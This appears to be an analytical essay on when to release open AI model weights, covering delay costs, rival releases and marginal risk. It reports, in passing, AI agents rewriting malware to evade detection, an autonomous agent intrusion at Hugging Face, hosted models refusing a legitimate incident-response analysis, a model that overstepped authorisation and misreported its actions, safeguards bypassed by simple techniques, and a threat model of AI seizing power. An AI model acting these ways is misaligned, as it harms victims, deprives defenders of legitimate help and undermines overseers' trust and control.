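Serious failures can have nothing to do with AI. In the days around the FBI alert, Microsoft 365 and several large American banks had outages, and the US aviation regulator halted flights nationwide for hours. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence connecting any of these events to Artex. A developer would withhold safe models if it treated every such event as a sign of misuse, but it would miss some real misuse if it required proof of a connection.

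### What hosted developers can see

Developers that keep their models on their own servers have detected kinds of misuse that OpenAI could not have found on public forums in 2019. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, reports that in mid-September the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored operation that had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a handful of them.

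Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further cases in much more detail. A Russian espionage group used Claude to run most of its operation against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. When security software recognised the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the software no longer recognised it. Anthropic could describe this process because it happened on Anthropic's own service. If the group had run an open model on its own computers, investigators would have had to reconstruct the process from what was left on the victims' machines.

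The Anthropic report, published in September 2026, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The public therefore learned of some of them up to nine months later, although Anthropic had shared information with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. A developer may know within weeks that a hosted stage has not been quiet, while outsiders still believe that it has. Anyone responsible for checking the developer's decision needs access to its findings before it publishes them.

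The report also found no malicious cyber activity on the more capable Claude Fable and Mythos. All the cyberattacks it describes used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic notes that safeguards greatly reduce what Fable and Mythos will do for an attacker. The lack of detected attacks is therefore evidence about the models together with their safeguards, and some attackers may have preferred a model that refused less. It is weak evidence of what would happen if anyone could download the weights and remove the safeguards. No one knows how many operations Anthropic failed to detect.

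### When quiet is good evidence

Even a short quiet interval is strong evidence if misuse would be frequent and visible. Spam, crude scams and mass scanning for weak passwords fit this description because they all need many attempts, and many of the recipients notice. In the table's case of five incidents a month, with one in five detected, 25 quiet days are enough to lower a 20% prior to the threshold.

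The NCSC describes current AI-assisted attacks as noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that this may change if future frameworks are designed for stealth. Ready-made frameworks also remove much of the delay before misuse begins. In 2019, anyone who wanted to misuse GPT-2 on a large scale first had to build the tools, but an attacker can now connect a new model to a framework such as Artex soon after the model's release. Six quiet months after the release of a capable open model would therefore be better evidence about this kind of attack today than they would have been for GPT-2.

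A developer can also look for events that usually come before serious harm, such as failed attempts, shared code and requests for help. These are more common than successful attacks, so evidence can arrive faster. They are useful only if they are more common for dangerous models than for safe ones. Talk about misusing GPT-2 rose and fell with press coverage, which made it a poor guide to danger. Working code for a phishing tool would have been a better guide, and OpenAI looked for such code but did not find any.

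A developer can also estimate d, the share of misuse that monitoring detects. It can ask a team to imitate attackers without telling the people who do the monitoring, then count how many of the team's attempts the monitors find. If they find 4 out of 20, d is roughly 20%, at least for attackers who behave like the team. If the weights are public, the team would have to run the model on its own machines and leave only the traces that a real attacker would.

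The developer can make these estimates before the stage begins and work out whether a quiet result could change its decision. With a 20% prior and a 10% threshold, quiet can justify release only if a dangerous model would stay quiet less than 44% of the time. A dangerous model would therefore have to produce an average of at least 0.8 detections during the stage, and somewhat more once the loss from delay is included. If the developer expects fewer, a longer stage or better monitoring may help. For rare disasters and secretive attackers, neither is likely to help enough, and testing directly what the modified model can do is a better use of the time.

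## What delay costs

In the running example, each month of delay loses 2 units of value, which is 2% of what a safe release would be worth today. At that rate the developer should run the six-month stage, but if the loss were above about 4.1 units a month, it should skip the stage. The developer therefore needs at least a rough idea of who loses what by waiting.

### What people lose

Delaying a release postpones some benefits and permanently removes others. A hospital that gets a model in July instead of January, and then uses it for two years, still gets two years of use. But if the hospital will switch to a better model at the end of next year regardless, it loses six months of use by starting in July. Developers replace their models often, so much of the loss from delay is probably permanent.

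Delaying the release of a model's weights holds up work that needs them, including research and defensive work that would make AI safer. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an opinion article, gives several examples of what people can do with the weights. Auditors can look for hidden faults before anyone relies on the model, specialists can fine-tune it for their own field, and organisations can use it without sending confidential data to its developer.

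Delay also leaves power with those who already have access, such as the developer's staff and chosen partners. AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which everyone else has to rent capable AI from a few firms. Commey accounts for this by letting a policy's benefits turn negative if it creates surveillance, dependency or exclusion. This loss is the hardest to quantify, and it may not grow in proportion to the delay. A head start of one month may matter little, while a year could be enough for a firm to win customers who never leave.

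### Turning the losses into a monthly cost

The cost of delay includes only the benefits users would gain beyond their best available alternative. Suppose 10,000 organisations would each gain $500 a month from the weights compared with having no model, but could already gain $400 a month from an existing one. A month's delay then costs each organisation $100, and all of them together $1 million. Comparing the weights with no model at all would overstate the total as $5 million.

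If a successor will replace the model in 50 months, releasing it today is worth $50 million. The running example scales this value to 100, so each month of delay costs 2, or $1 million, and the harm of 900 is $450 million.

A developer that forgot to subtract the value of the alternative would put the benefit at 500 and the loss from delay at 10 a month. The loss from a false alarm would look five times as large, so the stage's information would seem worth only 3.25 instead of 22.25. The break-even length would fall from 12.3 months to about 11 days. The same subtraction applies to harm, since attackers have alternatives too. A rival's release during the stage would change both figures.

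The model's useful life matters as much as its total value. Fifty months is long by current standards. If users would get the same total benefit of 100 within 10 months, each month of delay would reduce that benefit by 10, and the stage would be worthwhile only if it took about two and a half months or less.

Discounting, which means valuing a benefit less the later it arrives, has a smaller effect unless the rate is very high. The next table compares three ways to account for delay in the running example. Without any deduction for delay, the stage would have an expected value of 72.25, compared with 50 for releasing now.

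| Effect of delay | Expected value with a six-month stage | Break-even length |
|---|---|---|
| Postpones all benefits and harms, discounted at 5% a year | 70.5 | 7.5 years |
| Postpones all benefits and harms, discounted at 35% a year | 60.7 | 12.6 months |
| Removes 2 a month from a safe release and leaves the harm unchanged | 61.4 | 12.3 months |

The 35% discount rate is an illustrative assumption from Commey's baseline, applied continuously here. It would be extremely high if it reflected only impatience. It makes more sense if it also includes the chance that a successor will make the model obsolete, because a constant chance of obsolescence reduces the value of later benefits in the same way as a discount rate.

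The first two rows discount harm as well as benefits, since a dangerous model released later causes harm later. The running example keeps the harm at 900 however long the developer waits. This may overstate the harm from a late release, because by then people who want to misuse the model may have better tools.

### How weak the benefit estimates are

Most figures cited for the benefits of open models measure other things, such as how often people modify them. AI Frontiers reported in August 2025 that developers had shared more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. These counts show that many people experiment with open weights, but not how many of the modified versions anyone uses, or how much better they are than what the same people could have had without open weights.

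Comparing prices comes closer to measuring the benefit of released weights in money. Commey reports Meta's claim that developers can run Llama 3.1 405B on their own servers for about half of what GPT-4o would cost them. But Meta was promoting its own model, and the saving is a benefit only for tasks that Llama does as well as GPT-4o.

Commey also cites estimates that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026 for a long run on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks and defence. At advertised prices, the run would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The savings from using open models would be the same for attackers and defenders. AISI did not run the open models through the providers whose prices it used, and the figures leave out hardware, staff and fixing any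 flaws.

None of this is enough to estimate the figure that the example above set at $100 per organisation, and that figure can affect which release policy is best. Commey compared four release policies in 2,048 simulated cases with different assumptions. In the quarter of cases with the smallest benefits from wider access, keeping the model under controlled access was best 31.5% of the time, compared with 6.5% in the quarter with the largest benefits. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, so they are not probabilities. In the simulations, the size of the benefits affected which policy was best at least as much as how quickly attackers could find a substitute.

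A developer can still use a range. In the running example, any cost between 0 and 4.1 a month leads to the same decision about a six-month stage, so a developer confident that the cost lies between 1 and 3 needs no better estimate.

### How much hosted access makes up for

A developer can reduce the cost of delay by offering hosted access during the stage. If hosted access gives people half the benefit they would get from the weights, the cost falls from 2 a month to 1. A safe release after six months is then worth 94 instead of 88, and the stage's net gain over immediate release rises from 11.4 to 16.8. The break-even length doubles to 22.25 / 0.9025, or about 25 months.

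Assuming that controlled access provides half the benefit of open weights may be too generous. In Commey's baseline, controlled access provides a benefit of 0.08 a year, slightly less than a quarter of the 0.34 from open weights with safeguards. That share would make the running example's break-even length about 16 months. Commey's figures are also invented, and the true share varies between users. Somebody who uses a model to draft letters may lose almost nothing by using a hosted version, but a researcher who wants to examine its internal workings may lose nearly all the benefit.

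Hosted access can also continue if the developer decides against full release. So far, the example has given withholding a value of 0. Suppose instead that permanent hosted access to a safe model is worth 50, and that hosted access to a dangerous one is worth 0 on balance because the developer can shut it down. The decision threshold then falls:

50 × (1 − p) = 100 × (1 − p) − 900 × p, so p = 50 / 950 = 5.3%

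The developer's 5% prior is now just below the threshold. Releasing the weights is still worth 50, but hosted access alone is worth 47.5. A good hosted service therefore reduces both the loss from waiting and the need for full release.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

A hosted model can fail defenders of computer networks when they need it urgently, even though they have no obvious need to modify it. An intrusion at Hugging Face, the website for sharing models, showed this in July 2026.

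Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous system of AI agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. To work out what the agents had done, Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

Hugging Face first gave the records to leading hosted models. The records contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers, which kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. AI agents did the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. A later report, covered by Fortune (2026), identified the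 hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

This single case is good evidence that a hosted model can be a poor substitute for weights during an emergency, but weak evidence about how often this happens. The account also comes from a company with an interest in open models, which it hosts (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Commey points out that nobody ran a matched comparison, so we don't know how much GLM-5.2 contributed compared with another tool, or how quickly the hosted providers could have made an exception.

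The case also does not show that open weights would have prevented the attack. OpenAI later identified the main cause as one of its own unreleased research models, which it had been running with reduced safeguards. Ordinary hosted access to that model did not cause the intrusion, and it is not clear that publishing the model's weights would have stopped it.

The more important limit of this case for a developer deciding when to release is that Hugging Face already had an open model that could do the job. The case shows the value of having one such model, which is much larger than the value of getting another six months sooner. If Z.ai had still been withholding GLM-5.2 in July, Hugging Face would have had to try an older open model, which might or might not have been good enough.

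Providers and critical organisations can also meet this need without publishing weights. Commey suggests that providers could offer an emergency mode for identified responders, with separate workspaces and records that nobody can secretly alter. Critical organisations could also set up an approved model on their own servers before an attack. Hugging Face recommended having such a model ready and said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

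### Two delayed launches

OpenAI delayed two hosted models in 2026. These cases give an idea of how long a delay can be and what users lose, although neither involved publishing weights.

In June, the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request was about cybersecurity and came out of talks with two government offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology. OpenAI began the preview on 26 June. *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reports that around 20 companies took part, all with government approval.

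OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives the company's reasons for caution. Sol, the strongest version, had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not turned them into a complete working attack on its own. Since benchmarks can't capture every way of using a model, OpenAI paired stronger safeguards with a phased release. It also wanted to use the preview to learn whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work.

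OpenAI objected to making government approval of access the norm, because it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and foreign partners. The company did not quantify their loss. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared the models after technical tests and talks with the company. OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July, so the preview lasted 13 days.

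At the running example's rate, the loss from a 13-day delay would be about 0.9, so even a little useful information would justify it. Users also had alternatives in the meantime, such as GPT-5.5. OpenAI described Terra, the middle version, as competitive with that model at half the price, so for people who would have switched to Terra, much of the loss was paying the higher price for 13 more days. OpenAI could estimate that loss from its sales. Defenders who needed Sol's new abilities may have lost more, and a similar delay for every future model would leave them permanently two weeks behind.

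The second delay followed a bad test result. On 28 September, OpenAI said it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorisation and the other whether it reported its actions.

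News reports disagree about whether OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra or cancelled it. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, describes the cancelled October launch of a model expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. Users waited 17 to 47 days longer for an improved model, depending on the planned date in October.

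Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. This gives some idea of what users missed without GPT-6.1, though GPT-6.1 might have offered less because it was an earlier model than GPT-6.2. Whatever it would have added, most users lost it only until GPT-6.2 arrived. When a replacement comes quickly, more of the delayed model's benefit is never recovered, but the loss also ends sooner.

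OpenAI could have withdrawn either model from its own service after launch, but a developer can't recall published weights, so it has more reason to accept a delay with the same downsides.

### Does delay make the developer too powerful?

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, argues more broadly against delaying public access of any kind, not only the release of weights. It focuses mainly on AI systems that could seize power or help a small group do so.

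A developer may start using a new model for its own research long before the public can use it. If the model can do most of that research by itself, it will help build a more capable successor. A model with harmful goals, or one that serves only a few people, could pass those goals or loyalties on to the successor. By the time the successor is ready for public release, it may be too late to stop it, so a safety check just before public release would come at the wrong point.

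Delay widens the gap between what the developer has and what everyone else has. The public and governments understand less about what AI can do, outside safety researchers have to study weaker models, and power becomes more concentrated. According to the essay, giving selected partners access probably doesn't help much with this, and holding models back can make the eventual public release a larger and more dangerous jump. If so, each extra month of delay does more harm than the last, whereas the running example keeps the monthly harm at 2.

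The essay tentatively recommends against delaying public deployment unless the developer also slows down development and its own use of the model. Its examples include a first version of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had been using internally since 24 February 2026 but had not released to the public four months later. According to the essay, the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe, and releasing it soon after training would probably have been better.

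The essay concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, once models pose a real risk of catastrophic misuse. It also says that the biggest disadvantage of public deployment may be that rivals can use the model for their own AI research or train on its outputs, which would speed up AI development and leave less time to make it safe. The essay suggests that developers could block such uses, but this works only on a hosted model, because anyone with the weights could try to remove the block.

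A developer can give the whole public hosted access while withholding the weights, which would close much of the gap without giving up the safeguards. This is the best reply to using the essay as an argument for early weight release. The essay's argument is much stronger against a stage that admits only 20 companies. Public hosted access would still let the developer decide who can use the model and on what terms, so it does less to reduce the concentration of power than to improve public understanding.

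A developer that would keep using its model internally during the extra stage should count the wider gap in access between itself and outsiders as a drawback of delay. This drawback mostly disappears if the developer would also pause its own use.

### What drug regulators can measure

Drug approval involves a similar choice, and researchers have better data on both kinds of mistake. A regulator can approve a drug that does not work, which exposes patients to side effects without any benefit. It can also reject a drug that does work, which is the extreme case of delay because patients never get it.

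In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated how strict the US Food and Drug Administration should be to minimise the expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. They weighed the two mistakes using data on how much death and disability each disease causes in the United States. The usual standard for a conventional trial gives an ineffective drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing by luck.

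For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment in their analysis, Montazerhodjat and Lo found that the best limit on the chance of a false approval was 27.9%. That is more than ten times the usual 2.5%, because patients lose so much when they go without a working drug. For less deadly conditions such as prostate cancer, the best limit was below 2.5%. A journal version with the same title (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) also uses disease data to calibrate the two errors, false approval and false rejection.

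The difference between the two cancers depends partly on what patients have without the drug. If they have no good alternative, nearly all of a new drug's benefit counts. The same reasoning applies to AI releases. In the running example, if the benefit of a safe release doubled to 200 because users had nothing comparable, the decision threshold would rise from 10% to about 18% (200 / 1,100). If a good alternative cut the benefit to 50, the threshold would fall to about 5%.

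Developers should not use the 27.9% figure for model releases. It is the chance that an ineffective drug passes a trial, not the chance that an approved drug is dangerous. Unlike published weights, a drug can be withdrawn, and most of the harm from a bad drug falls on patients who chose to take it, while published weights may harm people who never used the model. The most important difference is that drug researchers can use records of death and disability to measure the harm of approving a bad drug and of rejecting a good one in the same unit, and AI developers have no measure as good.

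Regulators may lean towards delay. FEE's commentary *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that the victims of a bad drug are identifiable and appear in newspapers, while people who die waiting for a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". Users who miss out on a model are similarly hard to identify. A developer can make their loss more visible by asking applicants for early access what they would do with the weights and what they will use instead, then checking after release how many did what they had planned.

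## How rival releases and replication shorten the useful wait

So far in the running example, only the developer can end a stage. But another developer may publish an equally capable model before a stage ends. Withholding the first model then prevents little harm and deprives users of little benefit, so a test meant to inform the release decision is no longer very useful.

### A rival with a 10% monthly hazard

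Suppose the hazard rate of a rival release is 10% a month. The chance that no rival has released by month t is then e^(−0.1t), which is 90% after one month and 55% after six. Suppose also that the rival's model is dangerous only if the developer's is, and that releasing either model brings society the same benefits and harms. The stage's result is then useful only if it arrives before the rival releases its model.

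For a hazard rate of h a month, the net gain from the six-month stage over immediate release is:

Net gain = 22.8 × e^(−6h) − 1.9 × (1 − e^(−6h)) / h

The 22.8 is the quasi-option value calculated earlier, and each month of waiting loses 1.9 on average. The last fraction is the average wait in months, which is less than six because a rival release can end the wait early.

| Hazard rate a month | Average time until a rival releases | Chance of a rival release within six months | Net gain from the stage |
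|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0% | 11.4 |
| 5% | 20 months | 26% | 7.1 |
| 10% | 10 months | 45% | 4.0 |
| 15% | 6.7 months | 59% | 1.8 |
| 21% | 4.8 months | 72% | 0 |
| 30% | 3.3 months | 83% | −1.5 |

If a rival has a 10% chance of releasing each month, the average loss from waiting falls by a quarter, from 11.4 to 8.6, because the rival sometimes gives users what they want early. But the value of the information falls by 45%, from 22.8 to 12.5. If the rival releases in month five, the result is useless, even though users have already waited five months for it.

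A shorter stage can help when the hazard is high. Suppose, as before, that the detection rate rises steadily from 5% to 60% over the six months. At a hazard of 21% a month, a three-month stage would gain about 1.2, while the full six months would gain nothing. At 10%, the full six months would still gain more than a shorter stage. Hosted access also helps. If it gives users half the benefit of the weights, the six-month stage gains about 8 at a hazard of 10%, and the gain doesn't fall to zero until the hazard is near 39%.

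These figures all optimistically assume that an alarm stops the rival too, as it might if the developer published its findings and the rival took them seriously. If rivals ignore the alarm and the hazard stays at 10% a month, an equal model is 99% likely to become public within the 50 months of such a model's useful life. Withholding then only postpones the harm, and the stage leaves society about 9 worse off than immediate release would. The stage breaks even if an alarm has roughly a 70% chance of stopping rivals too. A developer that expects competition should therefore plan how to convince others of a bad result, unless it mainly wants the delay to give defenders time to prepare.

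### How quickly others have caught up

In an early example of replication, two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, replicated GPT-2 during its staged release. They did so in August 2019, about six months after OpenAI announced the model. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, some of the other groups that replicated GPT-2 chose a staged release themselves. A group that keeps its copy private gives the public no substitute, but it shows that one could soon appear.

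If we treat the students' model as the first rival release in six months, the estimated hazard is about 17% a month. But a single event is very weak evidence, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 93%.

More recent estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The usual measure is the lag between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well on the same tests.

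In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The shorter estimate comes from 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February.

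The longer figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or cannot sustain a long plan. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so neither lag measures success against a well-protected target.

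The lag varies with the ability tested, even for a single model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking. But it rated the model's overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which puts the lag at about six months.

AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. By late September, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that the model, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete attacks without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but an outside estimate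 puts GLM-5.3 at a similar distance from the frontier. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that on a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 scores where the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

The lag may not have grown after July, since AISI and Epoch AI used different tests. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI puts the May gap at 8 points on its general index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

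*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows that the measured lag of open models also depends on the date. The weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on a general index. By 3 December no open model had beaten Kimi, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. At release, Llama 3.1 405B had been 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days.

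Most of these lag estimates may be too short. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on nine public benchmarks but eight to ten months on eight private ones. Developers can train a model on public benchmark questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to how well a model handles new problems.

### What a lag means for a stage

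A developer whose model matches the best closed ones might therefore expect an open rival in about three to seven months. If the chance of a rival release stays constant from month to month, the six-month stage would gain about 2 with an average wait of seven months and lose about 2 with an average of three. The lag estimates therefore show that the decision is close but don't settle it.

The risk of a rival release is probably not constant. It seems to start low and rise later, since none of the open models in Raschka's examples caught up in less than two months. The expected lag then works more like a deadline. If a rival were certain to release at month five, the six-month stage would lose 9.5 and produce no usable result. A four-month stage would gain about 6.8, again assuming that an alarm would stop the rival.

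This deadline comes sooner for a developer that is behind the frontier. By the time Moonshot, the company that makes Kimi, published K3.1 Pro, competitors had been able to study a closed model of the same level for 64 days. Some of them may have nearly finished a comparable model.

A very large lead over other open models may push the deadline back. In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) found that among major language model releases, a model scoring 10 points above the best existing open one on a 100-point benchmark was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. The companies most able to match a leading model are therefore often the ones with the most to gain by charging for access. Habibi's data predate the recent wave of strong Chinese open models, so the pattern may have weakened. Competitors may also respond to one another's plans, which an exogenous hazard rate does not capture.

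### Why a lag is not the time to a usable substitute

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on when specific people can get a substitute that is good enough for a given purpose. Release dates are a poor guide to this. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, 11 days after announcing the model, but recommended running it on at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips). Commey points out that for anyone without such equipment, being able to download the model is far from being able to use it.

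An attacker may also find a substitute before any open model catches up. A spy agency could steal a closed model's weights, build its own model, or distil a hosted one by training a model on its outputs. A criminal group could buy resold access. Commey treats these as separate routes and adds their hazard rates. Suppose an attacker has a 10% monthly chance of getting a suitable open release, a 7% chance of finding resold access and a 3% chance of stealing the weights. If the routes are independent, the total is 20% a month, and the average wait is 5 months instead of the 10 it would be with open releases alone.

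Testing whether a rival model can do a specific job, and at what price, gives better evidence of whether it can substitute for a closed model than comparing average scores. When developers of open-source software fix a security flaw, the fix can become public before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. For this task, attackers already have an adequate substitute for a closed model, whatever the average lag. The result is weak evidence about whether GLM-5.3 could carry out a long intrusion against an alert security team.

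### Who gets a substitute first

A rival's open release gives everyone a substitute at once, but theft and resold access help only some people. Commey's model of release policy, which focuses on this difference, has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can search for substitutes while a developer withholds its model. Opportunistic attackers mostly act only when a capable model is easy to get. Defenders include the many organisations and volunteers who maintain software.

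Sophisticated adversaries and defenders each have their own rate of finding a substitute, λ. Commey's illustrative baseline sets λ at 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. At these rates, adversaries have a 58% chance of getting a substitute before defenders do.

Commey's Proposition 1 calculates how much time each group has the capability if the developer withholds its model. With a discount rate of ρ, the discounted time is:

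λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

At Commey's discount rate of 35% a year, withholding gives adversaries 2.09 discounted years of the capability and defenders 1.90, an advantage to adversaries of about 0.18 years, or two months. Adversaries gain some advantage from withholding whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Release could still be worse, because it would give both groups the capability immediately (2.86 discounted years each), and adversaries might do more with it.

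Proposition 2 asks how much capability an immediate release would add for a group by a given date, compared with withholding. If q is how useful the model is to the group, release adds:

q × e^(−λt)

The exponential is the chance that the group would still have no substitute after t years. With the baseline values, q is 1.10 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, so after one year release adds 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. Defenders gain slightly more even though the model is less useful to them, because more of them would otherwise go without. Opportunistic attackers may have almost no other way to get the capability, in which case release gives them nearly its full value.

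Commey gives two cases in which adversaries gain more from release than defenders do. In the first, adversaries substitute at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, and release adds 3.7 times as much capability for adversaries as for defenders. In the second, adversaries substitute much faster than defenders (2 a year against 0.5) but still gain more (0.68 against 0.61) because the model is five times as useful to them.

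Proposition 3 finds how fast adversaries must substitute before release becomes better than controlled access. Suppose that their having the capability does 1.1 units of harm a year, or 3.14 in total after discounting. Suppose also that release would be 2 units worse than control if adversaries could never find a substitute. The advantage of release is then:

−2 + 3.14 × λ / (λ + 0.35)

Releasing the weights is better than withholding them if λ is above about 0.61, meaning adversaries would find a substitute in less than 1.6 years on average. As λ increases, withholding prevents less of the harm they cause. But if release started out more than 3.14 units worse, for example because of opportunistic misuse, it would remain worse however quickly sophisticated adversaries found a substitute. If the benefits of release were large enough, it could also be better however slowly they found one.

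Under Proposition 4, the threshold also falls as independent defenders become more productive, provided that release reaches enough of them. In the baseline, open weights with safeguards have an effective reach of 0.87 among defenders, compared with 0.12 for controlled access, so this condition is easily met. It is harder to establish whether wider access produces that much extra protection, because organisations that download a model but never fix anything do not make anyone safer.

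Commey also considers a state that already has a substitute. Withholding the weights no longer affects what that state can do, but it may deprive defenders of a tool. Release is then better if the yearly gains from defence and other uses, minus any extra opportunistic misuse, exceed the discount rate times the one-time loss from being unable to recall the weights. With the baseline loss of 0.38, the net gains must exceed 0.13 a year.

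In the running example, suppose that half of the 900 in harm would come from groups that already have a substitute, while users have none. Release can then add only 450 in harm, so the decision threshold rises from 10% to 18%. Releasing now is worth 72.5 and the six-month stage about 70.4, so the developer should skip the stage even if no rival is likely to release. If half of the benefit also came from users with a substitute, the threshold would return to 10%. A developer that adjusts only the harm or only the benefit for substitutes can therefore wrongly skip the stage or wrongly run it.

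### How far the simulations can be trusted

Immediate release of open weights with safeguards was the best option in 43.6% of Commey's 2,048 simulated cases. Early access for selected defenders followed by public release was best in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and immediate release of open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

Opportunistic misuse affected the results more than the speed of sophisticated adversaries did. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of the quarter of cases with the slowest adversaries and 12.9% of the quarter with the fastest. When Commey sorted the cases by the amount of opportunistic misuse instead, controlled access was best in 2.5% of the lowest quarter and 38.2% of the highest. Even if a foreign government will soon have a similar model, that is therefore a weak argument for publishing one that unskilled criminals could use but cannot yet get.

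The shares also depend heavily on the range Commey allowed for each assumption. Controlled access was best in only 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges but in 32.3% with wider ones, almost as often as open weights with safeguards (33.4%).

Nobody has measured the substitution rates. Commey lists them among six missing quantities, along with the harm from attackers who would act only after a public release and the time defenders need to turn access into working protection. The model assumes that each group's rate stays constant and that the groups find substitutes independently. A rival's open release breaks the independence assumption because it gives both adversaries and defenders a substitute on the same day.

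### Marginal risk

Comparing a release with its substitutes is now a common standard for judging open models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or older technologies such as web search. In the running example, only this added harm counts toward the 900.

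*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps for assessing the risk of a release. The assessor specifies the threat, works out how large the risk already is without open models, and examines the existing defences. The assessor then finds evidence of what the release would add, judges how hard that addition would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

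To assess the marginal risk of phishing, for example, an assessor has to find out whether a model can write a convincing email, how well scammers write without it, and whether spam filters would stop the additional messages. Kapoor and colleagues looked at studies of seven kinds of misuse and found that most did not clearly assess the marginal risk. They argue that this explains much of the disagreement, because researchers were answering different parts of the question. They concluded that the evidence was insufficient, which does not mean that the marginal risk is small.

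### When small steps add up

This standard has a serious weakness because it can approve a long series of releases that together create a large risk. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the yearly chance of a disaster by no more than one percentage point above the current level. Twenty releases could each pass this test and together raise the chance by 20 points. If the last model had come first, the regulator would have rejected it. OpenAI's comparison of each version of GPT-2 with the previous one had the same weakness, but OpenAI could at least see the whole sequence. When the releases come from many companies, each company may consider only the risk its own release adds.

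The steps are less of a problem if each decision weighs the added harm against the added benefit. If each release does more good than harm, so does the whole series. The danger is approving a release just because its marginal risk is small, or leaving out some of its effects.

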